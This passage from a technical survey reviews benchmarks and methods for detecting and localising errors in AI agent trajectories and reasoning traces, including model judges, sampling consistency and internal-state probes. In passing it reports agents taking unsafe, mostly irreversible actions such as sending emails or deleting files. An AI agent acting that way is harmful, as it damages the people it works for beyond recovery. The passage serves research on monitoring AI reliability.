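Liu and colleagues call a trajectory hallucinated if it ends in a plausible answer that differs from the reference answer. They ran seven agent frameworks on questions about general knowledge, science, mathematics, everyday assistance and tool use. The benchmark has 693 trajectories with an average of 7.6 steps, and 443 of them are hallucinated. A judge has to decide whether a trajectory is hallucinated, name the responsible step and explain the cause. The errors fall into five categories:

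- planning: the plan contains an invented fact or a subgoal that does not fit the task
- retrieval: the agent searches for the wrong thing, finds false information or summarises a source wrongly
- reasoning: the agent makes a wrong inference or calculation
- human interaction: a user supplies false information, which the agent then relies on
- tool use: the agent omits a necessary call, makes an unnecessary or conflicting one, or enters the wrong arguments

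Ten annotators labelled the trajectories, aided by solutions and suggested labels from language models. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a trajectory was hallucinated, but only 77.9% of the time on which step was responsible.

Liu and colleagues removed runs that ended without an answer or had only one or two steps. They also removed every trajectory on which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 32B all agreed. This filter probably removed many easy cases, so the scores are likely lower than they would be on ordinary trajectories, especially for those four models, which were also among the 13 judges tested.

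### Detection and localisation scores

In the standard prompt, the judge sees the whole trajectory at once. The table gives results for seven of the judges. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and correct trajectories. The two middle columns are calculated from the published accuracy and average recall.

| Judge | Detection, macro-F1 | Hallucinated trajectories flagged | Correct trajectories passed | Responsible step named |
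|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.2 | 64% | 83% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.0 | 61% | 74% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6 | 81% | 48% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.6 | 72% | 55% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 52.1 | 64% | 40% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.8 | 52% | 54% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.4 | 16% | 92% | 7.2% |
| Random | 48.5 | about 50% | about 50% | 8.7% |

GPT-5 was the best detector, but its accuracy was only 70.6%, and flagging every trajectory would have given 63.9%.

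The last column covers only the hallucinated trajectories, and a judge that marks one of these as correct cannot name the responsible step. Missed detections therefore explain part of the gap between detection and localisation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each named the right step in about half of the hallucinated trajectories they flagged. Gemini's localisation score was higher because it flagged more of the hallucinated trajectories, but it also flagged about half of the correct ones. The rest of the gap is probably due to the extra work of tracing an error to its source. An implausible final answer is enough reason to flag a trajectory, but it does not show which of seven or eight steps went wrong.

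Localisation accuracy also varied greatly by category.

| Category | Hallucinated trajectories | Average of five proprietary models | Average of eight open models | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 67 | 26.9% | 5.8% | GPT-5, 31.3% |
| Retrieval | 82 | 34.6% | 11.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45.1% |
| Reasoning | 118 | 54.9% | 13.9% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 64.4% |
| Human interaction | 73 | 47.9% | 17.0% | GPT-5 mini, 61.6% |
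| Tool use | 103 | 11.6% | 6.3% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 19.4% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that judges score low on tool use because they have trouble tracking the environment's state. Also, almost a third of tool-use errors are missing calls, which leave no false statement for a judge to find. Unclear labels are unlikely to explain the low scores, because annotators' initial agreement on the responsible step was highest on tool-use tasks, at 85.4%.

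### One pass or growing prefixes

The step-by-step prompt gives the judge successively longer prefixes of the trajectory and locates the error at the first step the judge flags, as Tyen and colleagues did with reasoning traces. Liu and colleagues tested this with three models. Each table cell gives the result for showing the whole trajectory at once, followed by the result for showing successively longer prefixes.

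| Judge | Detection, macro-F1 | Responsible step named | Tokens per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.2, 68.5 | 32.7%, 42.7% | 7,426, 25,454 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 52.1, 51.1 | 19.0%, 35.9% | 6,494, 11,457 |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.8, 52.2 | 21.2%, 31.2% | 5,017, 15,630 |

Giving the judge growing prefixes of the trajectory improved localisation by 10 to 17 points but hardly changed detection. The judge has less text to search at each step, and stopping at the first alarm suits the task of finding the earliest responsible step. However, the judge has no access to later steps, so it might flag an error that turns out not to matter, such as the misspelling in the museum example. False alarms also become more of a problem in long records, as in the first-alarm calculation for mathematical steps.

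An earlier study, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), introduced Who&When, a dataset with much longer records. It contains 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team, and have up to 130 steps. The judge is told that the run failed and has to name the responsible agent and step. The table gives GPT-4o's step accuracy with and without the task's correct answer in the prompt. In the halving method, the judge repeatedly picks which half of the remaining log contains the mistake.

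| Method | Generated teams, with answer | Generated teams, without answer | Magentic-One, with answer | Magentic-One, without answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Growing prefixes | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Halving | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

Prefixes did better than the whole log in every column, but without the answer, every method did worse than random guessing on the generated teams. The differences on Magentic-One are only a few logs, and every method's accuracy fell to nearly zero on the longest Magentic-One logs. The whole log was better for finding the rough location, giving a step within five of the right one in 43% of Magentic-One cases, compared with 34% for prefixes. It was also the best way to identify the responsible agent, with an accuracy of 51% to 55%.

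### Results with later methods and models

Later methods have done considerably better on Who&When. *FALAT* (2026), which searches along the dependencies between steps, reached a step accuracy of 46.0% on the generated teams and 29.1% on Magentic-One. Training also helps. The 8-billion-parameter model trained in *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) outperformed much larger general models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

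Long runs remain difficult for newer general models. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 1,423 trajectories from software engineering, work in a computer terminal and biological data analysis. People had marked the first mistake, whether or not the agent later recovered from it. The table gives each judge's F1 score for detecting faulty runs, then the share of faulty runs in which the judge named the exact first mistake.

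| Judge | Software | Terminal | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9, 21.9% | 87.2, 32.3% | 80.0, 63.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1, 26.8% | 88.1, 29.9% | 73.8, 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.8, 7.2% | 88.2, 24.6% | 73.3, 39.5% |
| Flagging every run | 67.5, – | 85.7, – | 54.3, – |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting failure is much easier than locating it. On software and terminal work, though, the best detection scores are only two or three points higher than those from flagging every run. The biology runs averaged 10 steps, compared with about 30, which probably helps explain why errors were easier to locate in them. On software, GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the first mistake in 48.7% of faulty runs.

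### Failures without a single responsible step

A failed run may not contain a single decisive mistake. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures from simulated airline and retail customer service. Only 66 of them (11.1%) contained an action that made the goal unreachable. In the others, the agent gave up or stopped while success was still possible. The share of failures with such an action depends heavily on the task and the agent, and reached 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks.

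If annotators label the point where the agent gave up as the responsible step, a rule that always picks the last step can score very well. Naagarajan and Streif found that this rule was right in 96% of one set of retail failures. On Magentic-One, it scored 12%, higher than any of the three original methods in the Who&When table.

One way to get more certain labels is to create the failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and kept only if it then failed. The cause of each failure is known, but inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than an agent's own.

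### How far these tests measure self-evaluation

The judge in these experiments is usually a different model from the agent. Most of the AgentHallu trajectories came from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, neither of which was a judge. GPT-5 was a judge but produced only 55 of the 693 trajectories, so its scores mostly measure how well it judges other models' steps. In Who&When, GPT-4o was both the main judge and the model behind the generated teams. Zhang and colleagues tried other judges only on the Magentic-One logs, so it is unclear how judging its own output affected GPT-4o's scores.

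Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested self-evaluation by having five models compute P(True) for their own complete trajectories. The AUROC for predicting success was 0.75 to 0.85 on function-calling tasks, but only 0.23 to 0.66 on airline customer service. The airline figures are imprecise because there were only 50 tasks. Each score also covers a whole trajectory, so it does not locate the error.

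Agents sometimes notice mistakes during a run without a separate prompt. Rahman and colleagues found that in 38.5% of runs with a mistake, the agent never acknowledged the first one. When no error message or other visible sign pointed to the mistake, agents caught it only about one time in seven.

### Resampling actions

Researchers have applied sampling consistency to agents, but mainly to predict whether a task will succeed. In *Don't Overthink It* (2026), the agent sampled several possible next actions at each step. Steps with at least 75% agreement belonged to successful runs more often than steps with less than 50%. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) compared complete runs and detected failures with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78. Neither result shows that low agreement identifies the step responsible for a failure.

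Once two runs diverge, the fifth action in one may respond to a different situation from the fifth action in the other. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares actions only when runs reach the same state, which includes what the agent has learned so far. The score for a state is the share of pairs of runs that take the same action there. In one household task, five of ten runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop, so 20 of the 45 pairs matched, for a score of 0.44. All ten runs succeeded, so the disagreement was between two good ways to start. The overall consistency score predicted task success with an average AUROC of 0.811 across all tests, but Ma and colleagues did not test the scores for single states against labelled errors.

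Resampling the next action from a prefix is safe if the software does not carry out the sampled actions. Bouchard and Chauhan tried this with GPT-4o mini on the airline tasks, and the AUROC for predicting success was at most 0.588. They suggest that complete reruns are more informative because they also show what the actions lead to.

Complete reruns require the software to restore the original state. This is often possible for a coding agent working on a copy of a project, but not for one that has sent an email, made a payment or deleted the only copy of a file. Of the 65 unsafe actions Rahman and colleagues identified in their trajectories, 75% were irreversible. Even harmless actions can be hard to replay, because a web page may have changed. In customer-service tests, a rerun also produces a new conversation with the simulated user, so some of the disagreement between runs may come from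 the user's replies.

When the state can be restored, replay can locate a turning point that judges miss. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates the chance of success after each step by continuing the run from there many times. In one attempt to fix a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded after step 5 and none did after step 6. By then the agent had settled on a wrong explanation and begun a harmless file search. Three of four judges chose step 17, where the agent first wrote out the wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth chose step 49. In another run, two GPT-6 judges came much closer, choosing the step just before the estimated chance of success dropped sharply.

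## Testing whether a detector finds faulty reasoning

A detector can predict that an answer is wrong without finding an error in the reasoning. If a question has one right answer and ten samples give ten different answers, at least nine are wrong, regardless of the reasoning. Many tests count such predictions as successes because their labels show only whether the final answer was correct. Two studies from May 2026 test for more than this. One changes the answers but keeps the reasoning, which shows how much each detector depends on the answer. The other trains a detector on labelled steps and measures how often it finds the first error.

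### Changing the answer and keeping the reasoning

Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, apply two edits to models' responses. FORCE replaces the final answer with the correct one, always in the same format. REMOVE deletes the lines that announce the answer. Each response keeps its original label, so a response that gave a wrong answer still counts as wrong after FORCE has corrected it. The edits would change the pens solution like this:

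| Original | After FORCE | After REMOVE |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96 | 12 × 8 = 96 | 12 × 8 = 96 |
| 96 − 15 = 71 | 96 − 15 = 71 | 96 − 15 = 71 |
| 71 / 9 = 7.89 | 71 / 9 = 7.89 | 71 / 9 = 7.89 |
| Final answer: 7.89 | Final answer: 9 | – |

A detector that recognises the faulty subtraction should still recognise it in all three versions.

The experiment used four sets of questions: BBH-Tracking (people swapping objects), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and part of CausalT5K (judging causal claims). Five models, including Gemma 3 27B and Nemotron 30B, generated ten reasoning traces per question at a temperature of 0.3. Zollicoffer and colleagues compared eight detectors, including exact repetition of the final answer, semantic entropy, an NLI score like SelfCheckGPT's, and RACE. RACE combines agreement between reasoning paths, uncertainty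 about the answer, coherence within a trace, and the fit between the trace and its answer.

The table shows results for two of the models. Each cell gives the AUROC, on a scale of 100, under FORCE and then under REMOVE. TRACT is the study's own detector.

| Detector | GPQA, Gemma | GPQA, Nemotron | MATH-500, Gemma | MATH-500, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | 50.00, 50.00 | 50.00, 50.00 | 50.00, 55.44 | 50.00, 57.98 |
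| Semantic entropy | 50.00, 50.00 | 50.00, 50.00 | 50.00, 61.32 | 50.00, 79.72 |
| NLI agreement | 56.29, 55.59 | 32.47, 33.51 | 70.18, 70.11 | 71.43, 73.09 |
| RACE | 24.28, 59.01 | 60.92, 50.68 | 36.88, 70.02 | 59.21, 68.94 |
| TRACT | 73.93, 73.93 | 74.26, 78.98 | 79.68, 79.63 | 67.06, 62.69 |

A detector that uses only the answers must score an AUROC of 50 under FORCE, because all ten responses to every question end in the same answer. Agreement is then perfect and semantic entropy is zero for every question, so every comparison between a wrong and a right response is a tie, which AUROC counts as half. Repeated answers and semantic entropy both scored exactly 50.00 in all 20 combinations of model and question set. This confirms that they ignore the reasoning, but that isn't a flaw in detectors meant to judge answers, because FORCE removes the differences between answers that they rely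 on.

RACE does use the reasoning, yet its results changed greatly with how the answer was presented. For Gemma on GPQA, its AUROC was 24.28 under FORCE and 59.01 under REMOVE. The lower figure is much worse than guessing, since RACE rated the wrong response as more reliable in about three quarters of pairs. With at most 198 questions, each AUROC has a margin of error of at least 8 points or so, which is far too small to explain the gap. The low score under FORCE is also surprising because a faulty derivation there ends in a correct answer that does not follow from it, and a detector that measures the fit between the two should flag such responses more easily.

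NLI agreement was much more stable, except on CausalT5K. On MATH-500, it scored between 64 and 73 for all five models under both edits. On GPQA, it scored between 46 and 57 for four models and well below 50 for Nemotron. Stability alone does not show that a detector finds faulty reasoning, because a detector that assigned random scores would also get about 50 under both edits. On CausalT5K, NLI agreement scored exactly 50.00 under FORCE for every model, which suggests that the texts it compared had become identical.

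REMOVE deletes the statement of the final answer, but the last calculation often contains the same result, as 7.89 does in the pens solution. This may explain why semantic entropy reached 79.72 for Nemotron on MATH-500. A high score under REMOVE is therefore weak evidence that a detector evaluates the reasoning.

### TRACT: scoring the style of the traces

TRACT needs no NLI model and no access to token probabilities. It computes eleven statistics from the text of the ten traces:

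- **Coherence:** question marks per step, words per step, and the share of steps that are no longer than the step before
- **Structure:** whether hedging words such as "maybe" become more frequent, whether step lengths become more erratic, the share of steps with a colon, the length of the longest step, and the number of steps in the longest trace
- **Content:** how much the traces' words differ at the middle step and at the last step, and how often consecutive steps repeat a capitalised word

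TRACT rescales each statistic to limit the effect of extreme values, then adds the results with fixed weights to get a suspicion score. Colons and a long step lower the score, and the other nine statistics raise it.

The difference in words between two steps with word sets A and B is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. "So each pupil gets 9 pens" and "So each pupil gets 7.89 pens" share five of their seven distinct words, which gives a difference of 0.29. "So each pupil gets 9 pens" and "9 pens each" have a difference of 0.50, although both give the same answer. TRACT can therefore penalise a change of wording more than a change of answer.

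Long explanatory steps use questions and repetition differently from terse calculations, so TRACT reduces the weight of the coherence and content statistics in such text. If w is the average number of words per step, their weight is

1 − exp(−(w − 28)² / 100).

The weight is zero at 28 words per step and 0.96 at both 10 and 46 words. The formula therefore restores these statistics in the wordiest text, where the stated reason for reducing them should apply most.

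TRACT had the highest AUROC of the eight detectors in 14 of the 20 combinations under REMOVE, which is the fairer comparison because TRACT deletes answer announcements before it computes anything. This deletion also largely guarantees that its scores are stable across the two edits, and on BBH-Tracking and CausalT5K they were identical for every model. On MATH-500, TRACT's three content statistics alone reached an AUROC of 80.3. Two of them compare the traces with one another, so much of TRACT's success in mathematics seems to come from a simple form of sampling consistency.

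On unedited responses, combining TRACT with answer repetition raised TRACT's average AUROC by 3 to 20 points for every model. Zollicoffer and colleagues report slightly larger gains, but they chose the best method to combine with TRACT for each set of questions after measuring the results. Someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right has no reason to discard the information in it.

*SELFDOUBT* (2026) uses similar clues from a single trace instead of TRACT's ten samples. Its main score, the hedge-to-verify ratio, measures whether explicit checking offsets the doubts the model expresses.

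### Why answer labels cannot test localisation

These tests still label each trace by its final answer. A trace counts as wrong even if only the last of its ten steps contains an error, and it counts as right if it contains two errors that cancel out. Zheng and colleagues found errors in about half of the correct-answer solutions to their hardest competition problems. A detector that flagged those solutions would have a lower AUROC under FORCE and REMOVE, even though it had found faulty reasoning.

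TRACT also combines all ten traces into one score per question, so it cannot rank the steps of a trace or even show which of the ten traces is wrong. Its score may partly reflect how hard the question is, since hard questions tend to produce longer and more hesitant traces.

In the experiment closest to locating errors, Zollicoffer and colleagues revealed GPQA traces one step at a time and recorded how much each detector's score changed. The scores from RACE and answer repetition changed most when the answer appeared. Those from NLI agreement and semantic entropy changed mostly in the early steps, and TRACT's changed fairly evenly throughout. The researchers regard TRACT's pattern as the best, which makes sense for a detector meant to use the whole trace. But if a detector locates errors, its score should change sharply at the faulty step and little elsewhere. The researchers did not compare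 the score changes with marked errors.

Improving answer-level detection can make localisation harder. Before running a detector, *Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) removes steps that seem to contribute little to the final answer. It trains a small network to recognise these steps, using the attention the model gives each step when it writes the answer. In one test, the filter worked best when it removed about 70% of the steps. On TruthfulQA, it raised the AUROC of perplexity for Qwen3 8B from 58.17 to 63.46. However, an early step tends to get little attention if later steps repeat its result. The filter could therefore delete the subtraction that first produced 71 and keep a later sentence that only repeats the number.

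The same study compared SelfCheckGPT, P(True) and RACE on two reasoning models and four kinds of task. AUROCs ranged from 47 to 63 for SelfCheckGPT, 43 to 76 for P(True) and 59 to 81 for RACE. RACE beat SelfCheckGPT in seven of the eight combinations of model and task. All these figures are for unedited responses and final answers, so they do not show which method would find a faulty step.

### GeoReason: detecting jumps in internal states

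Alvarez and Baheri trained and tested their detector, GeoReason, on labelled steps. It averages the model's internal states over the tokens of each step, so that a trace becomes a path of points in a high-dimensional space. The idea is that the points are fairly evenly spaced when the reasoning is correct, while an error produces a sudden jump. If five steps lie at 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 3.0 and 3.1 along one direction, the distances between neighbours are 0.1, 0.1, 1.8 and 0.1, so only the fourth step stands out, although the fifth is even further from the start. Measuring the distance between neighbouring steps could therefore separate an error from the steps that build on it.

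GeoReason has two versions. The first, called the teacher, uses the step labels of the trace it is scoring. It measures every point relative to the average of the correct steps and selects the 16 directions in which errors differ most from correct steps. A small network then turns the position, speed, acceleration and change of direction of the path into a probability of error. The teacher cannot score a new trace, because it needs the labels that a detector is supposed to predict. Alvarez and Baheri treat it as an upper bound on what the internal states reveal.

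A user could run only the second version, the student. It is a recurrent network that reads the unlabelled points forwards and backwards. Alvarez and Baheri trained it on the step labels and the teacher's probabilities. The student requires white-box access and a complete trace, but no extra samples.

The table gives results on ProcessBench and on PRM800K, another set of mathematical solutions with human labels for each step. Each cell gives the AUROC over all steps, then first-error accuracy.

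| Detector | ProcessBench | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|
| GeoReason teacher | 91.0, 68.7% | 98.5, 88.4% |
| GeoReason student | 75.0, 34.4% | 99.8, 92.9% |
| Linear probe | 67.8, 24.4% | 91.3, 68.8% |
| LLM-Check, based on attention | 61.9, 43.8% | 48.0, 49.2% |
| Token entropy | 57.1, 46.3% | 54.5, 43.8% |
| Perplexity | 51.2, 43.2% | 45.8, 39.0% |

On ProcessBench, the student scored 18 points higher than token entropy in AUROC but 12 points lower at finding the first error. As with the linear probe, recognising the steps after the first error raises the AUROC. Token entropy's 46.3% on that task may partly reflect error-free traces in which it flagged no step.

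The student's near-perfect results on PRM800K depended on having that dataset in its training data. When Alvarez and Baheri left PRM800K out of training, the student's AUROC there fell from 99.8 to 51.3 and its first-error accuracy fell from 92.9% to 9.7%. It had presumably learned something specific to that dataset. Leaving out ProcessBench lowered the student's AUROC on ProcessBench from 75.0 to 62.5 but raised its first-error accuracy from 34.4% to 38.7%, which again shows that the two measures can move in opposite directions.

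Changing the language model was just as damaging. The student's AUROC was about 94 when it read traces with the same model in training and testing, but with different models it ranged from 33.4 to 58.5, and first-error accuracy ranged from 27.0% to 35.4%. Different models represent the same information in different ways, so a direction that signals an error in Qwen may mean something else in Mistral. A user would probably have to train a new student for each model, which requires labelled steps.

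The teacher's AUROC stayed between 90.1 and 91.7 across models, which Alvarez and Baheri take as evidence of a stable signal. However, the teacher's use of labels could produce part of this result without any such signal. Suppose three correct steps and one wrong step are random points from the same distribution. The teacher measures distance from the average of the correct steps, so those steps lie closer to it. Their expected squared distance is 2/3 of the variance, while the wrong step's is 4/3. The wrong step is therefore typically about 1.4 times as far away, which means the teacher's score is not a clean upper bound.

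Alvarez and Baheri also prove a guarantee for locating the first error. Let β be the chance that the error fails to raise the ideal score by a clear margin, α the chance that the estimated scores are too inaccurate, and δ a bound on the chance of a false alarm at each earlier step. For an error at step τ, the chance of finding it is then at least

1 − α − β − (τ − 1)δ.

With α = β = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, this gives 86% for an error at step 3 but 62% for one at step 15. As with a model judge, late errors are harder to locate. The guarantee is useful only if real errors produce a clear margin, which is an assumption of the proof.

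### Scoring steps while the model writes

GeoReason's student needs the finished trace, but a detector that reads only the text so far could stop a model before it builds on an error. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained two probes for this purpose. One predicts whether the current sentence introduces false or unsupported content, and the other whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong overall. The second probe's score can fall if the model corrects itself.

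Both probes use the model's internal states over the current sentence, weighting the last token about 2.7 times as heavily as the first because the model has processed more of the sentence by then. Claude 4.5 labelled the training data of more than 10,000 traces and 200,000 steps, and people checked a sample. The researchers also removed traces with implausible label sequences, such as a sudden leap from faulty reasoning to a correct conclusion, which may have excluded some of the harder cases.

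| Model that wrote the traces | Steps, AUROC | Whole trace, AUROC | Whole trace, accuracy | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.8 | 72.7 | 78.0% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.7 | 81.1 | 76.1% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 93.3 | 92.2 | 87.5% | 48.3% |

The last column shows that calling every Llama trace wrong would give an accuracy of roughly 73.5%, so the detector's 78.0% is only a small improvement. Its gain for DeepSeek is much larger.

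For Llama, the step probe caught only 31% to 34% of the wrong steps in the first third of a trace, compared with over 80% in the last third. In both parts, about three quarters of its alarms were correct. When the first error comes early, the first alarm will therefore often fall on a later step that depends on it. By then the model may have written many sentences that rely on the error, so checking during generation helps less. Lowering the alarm threshold for early steps would catch more of these errors but also raise more false alarms.

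The streaming study compares its probes only with other detectors that read internal states, so it does not show whether the probes outperform sampling or self-evaluation.

### SelfCheckGPT and P(True) as step-level baselines

Alvarez and Baheri did not run SelfCheckGPT or P(True). They write that SelfCheckGPT reduces a trace to one confidence value, but the original method scores every sentence. Some comparisons add a step that reduces these scores to a single value. In OpenHalDet, for instance, Li and colleagues average each sentence's contradiction probability over the samples and use the highest average as the response's score. If three sentences have averages of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.30, the response gets 0.85. A localisation test would only need to keep a record of which sentence had the highest average, in this case the second.

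Li and colleagues also changed the sentence score to use the contradiction probability directly. The earlier example, in which the sample does not mention the fact, would therefore score 0.08 instead of 0.8. Researchers comparing detectors have to state which version of SelfCheckGPT they use and how they combine the sentence scores.

P(True) is just as easy to apply to steps, since it takes one short prompt per step. *Reasoning with Confidence* (Ni, Fadeeva et al., 2025) includes this version among its baselines. Its sampling methods use prefix resampling to generate ten alternative steps at each position, then compute semantic entropy and two other measures of agreement. A 20-step trace therefore requires 200 new steps for sampling and 20 prompts for P(True).

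As with claims, semantic entropy can be low even when most alternatives contradict a reasoning step. In the pens problem, nine of ten alternatives to the second step gave 81 and one gave 71, so the entropy is only 0.33, although nearly every alternative contradicts the step the model wrote.

Their own method trains a network with fewer than 10 million parameters on the model's attention and token probabilities. They report that it matched or beat process reward models up to 810 times its size. Unlike GeoReason's student, networks trained only on mathematics also worked on planning and general knowledge questions, although each was trained for a specific model. DeepSeek-R1 labeled the steps, with access to the reference answers. Its labels matched human labels on 95% of 17,067 steps from PRM800K and on 87% to 99% of the steps in six smaller sets.

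In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, Liu and colleagues tested P(True) and sampling consistency on the same steps. They sampled 20 traces per question at temperature 1, used an NLI model to find each step's closest match in each of the other traces, and averaged those match scores to score the step. They also trained a network, GIBS, to predict which steps would recur in correct solutions, taking into account how the steps depend on one another.

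The table gives AUROCs on a scale of 100. MoreHopQA questions require combining several facts. The MoreHopQA rows exclude any wrong steps after the first error in each faulty trace.

| Dataset and model | P(True) | Token entropy | NLI agreement | GIBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2 | 41.1 | 71.0 | 69.1 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 51.6 | 52.0 | 74.5 | 72.9 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 Reasoning | 52.5 | 46.2 | 66.0 | 78.9 |
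| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 58.6 |
| MATH, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 50.6 | 51.9 | 53.1 | 58.1 |
| MATH, Phi-4 Reasoning | 52.8 | 51.9 | 60.4 | 69.5 |
| MoreHopQA first errors, Llama 3.1 8B | 51.3 | 55.7 | 53.8 | 61.6 |
| MoreHopQA first errors, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 51.5 | 60.0 | 71.1 | 78.9 |
| MoreHopQA first errors, Phi-4 Reasoning | 50.9 | 68.4 | 66.3 | 68.4 |

P(True) was close to chance or worse in every row. NLI agreement worked well on grade-school problems but was barely above chance on competition mathematics for two of the three models. This fits the earlier difficulty with free resampling, since harder problems can be solved in more ways. Token entropy was as good as GIBS on first errors for Phi-4 Reasoning, and it needs no training or other traces.

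NLI agreement had an important advantage over P(True). Liu and colleagues compared each step only with traces that reached the known correct answer, whereas P(True) had no such help. A user with a new question does not know which traces are correct. To find out how much this matters, they trained GIBS on MoreHopQA with different reference traces and scored all the steps:

| Reference traces | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | Phi-4 Reasoning |
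|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with the correct answer | 64.7 | 80.8 | 66.2 |
| Those with the most common answer | 57.3 | 78.4 | 66.1 |
| All | 51.9 | 64.8 | 55.5 |

Using the most common answer worked nearly as well as using the correct one for two models, but not for Llama, whose most common answer was often wrong. Using all traces, as SelfCheckGPT does, lowered the AUROC by 11 to 16 points. The NLI figures in the larger table are therefore probably better than a user who doesn't know the correct answer could expect.

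The comparison also used a weak form of self-evaluation, P(True). Liu and colleagues tested PARC, an existing method that identifies which earlier steps a step relies on and judges the step in light of them. Over all MoreHopQA steps, PARC's AUROCs were 58.9, 63.7 and 60.6 for the three models, compared with 52.3, 51.8 and 50.9 for P(True). PARC also beat NLI agreement for two of the models, although NLI agreement used the correct answers. A low score for P(True) is therefore not enough to dismiss step-level self-evaluation.

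NLI agreement did best on PRM800K, where people had labelled the steps of GPT-4's solutions. Averaging each step's match over all the steps of the other traces gave an AUROC of 81.8, while using only the best match gave 76.7 and GIBS gave 65.6. The solutions came without token probabilities, so Liu and colleagues could not include P(True).

They also had people identify the faulty step in 100 wrong MoreHopQA traces, 50 from DeepSeek and 50 from Phi-4. The step with the lowest GIBS confidence was the faulty one in 40 of the DeepSeek traces and 30 of the Phi-4 traces.

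## Errors that repeat across samples

In an example from *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a model answered three times that 3691 is not a prime number. It is prime, so a detector comparing the answers would have found perfect agreement on a false answer. A self-consistent error is a false answer that a model gives in nearly every sample. Sampling consistency cannot expose such an error, and self-evaluation may also miss it because the same model judges the answer.

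### Why more samples do not help

The argument has four steps:

1. A consistency score depends only on the pattern of agreement, meaning which samples support, contradict or omit a claim.
2. A true claim and a false claim can have the same pattern.
3. They then get the same score, so any threshold either accepts both or flags both.
4. More samples only measure the pattern more precisely. If a model gives a wrong capital in 95% of its answers to one question and the right capital in 95% of its answers to another, a thousand samples will put both figures close to 95%.

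To answer this argument, a detection method has to make one of the first two steps false. It can use information other than agreement, such as the model's internal states or an encyclopedia, or it can change how the samples are drawn so that true and false claims no longer produce the same pattern.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, mostly from professional exams. They compared each answer with the answers to three altered versions of the question, using ten kinds of alteration such as rewording, translating or reordering the options. Of the 20,792 answers with a consistency of at least 0.8, 5.8% were wrong, compared with 34% of the other 2,378. The consistent answers still accounted for 60% of all errors, and requiring perfect agreement hardly changed this.

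A better formula for measuring agreement between samples is unlikely to help much. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, trained a neural network on labelled answers to find the best detector that uses only this agreement. On two sets of short questions, the best existing scores performed nearly as well as the network. The network only approximates the best possible detector, but the result suggests that existing methods already extract most of the information that agreement provides.

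### How often errors repeat, and which detectors miss them

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines self-consistent errors strictly. A model answers a question once at temperature 0 and 15 more times at temperature 0.5. If the first answer is wrong and an NLI model finds that all 16 answers mean the same thing, the error is self-consistent. If even one sample differs in meaning, the error is inconsistent.

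The number of self-consistent errors depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1, which SelfCheckGPT used, a model gives a wrong one-word answer a probability of 0.8 and the right answer 0.2. All 15 samples will then give the wrong answer 4% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all 15 samples give it 40% of the time.

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors fell sharply with model size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total in larger models. These errors may differ between model sizes, since a larger model may correct some and consistently give wrong answers to other questions.

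To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built test sets that each contained only one kind of error and the same number of errors. The table gives the average AUROC over four models and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. They trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on the other.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 |
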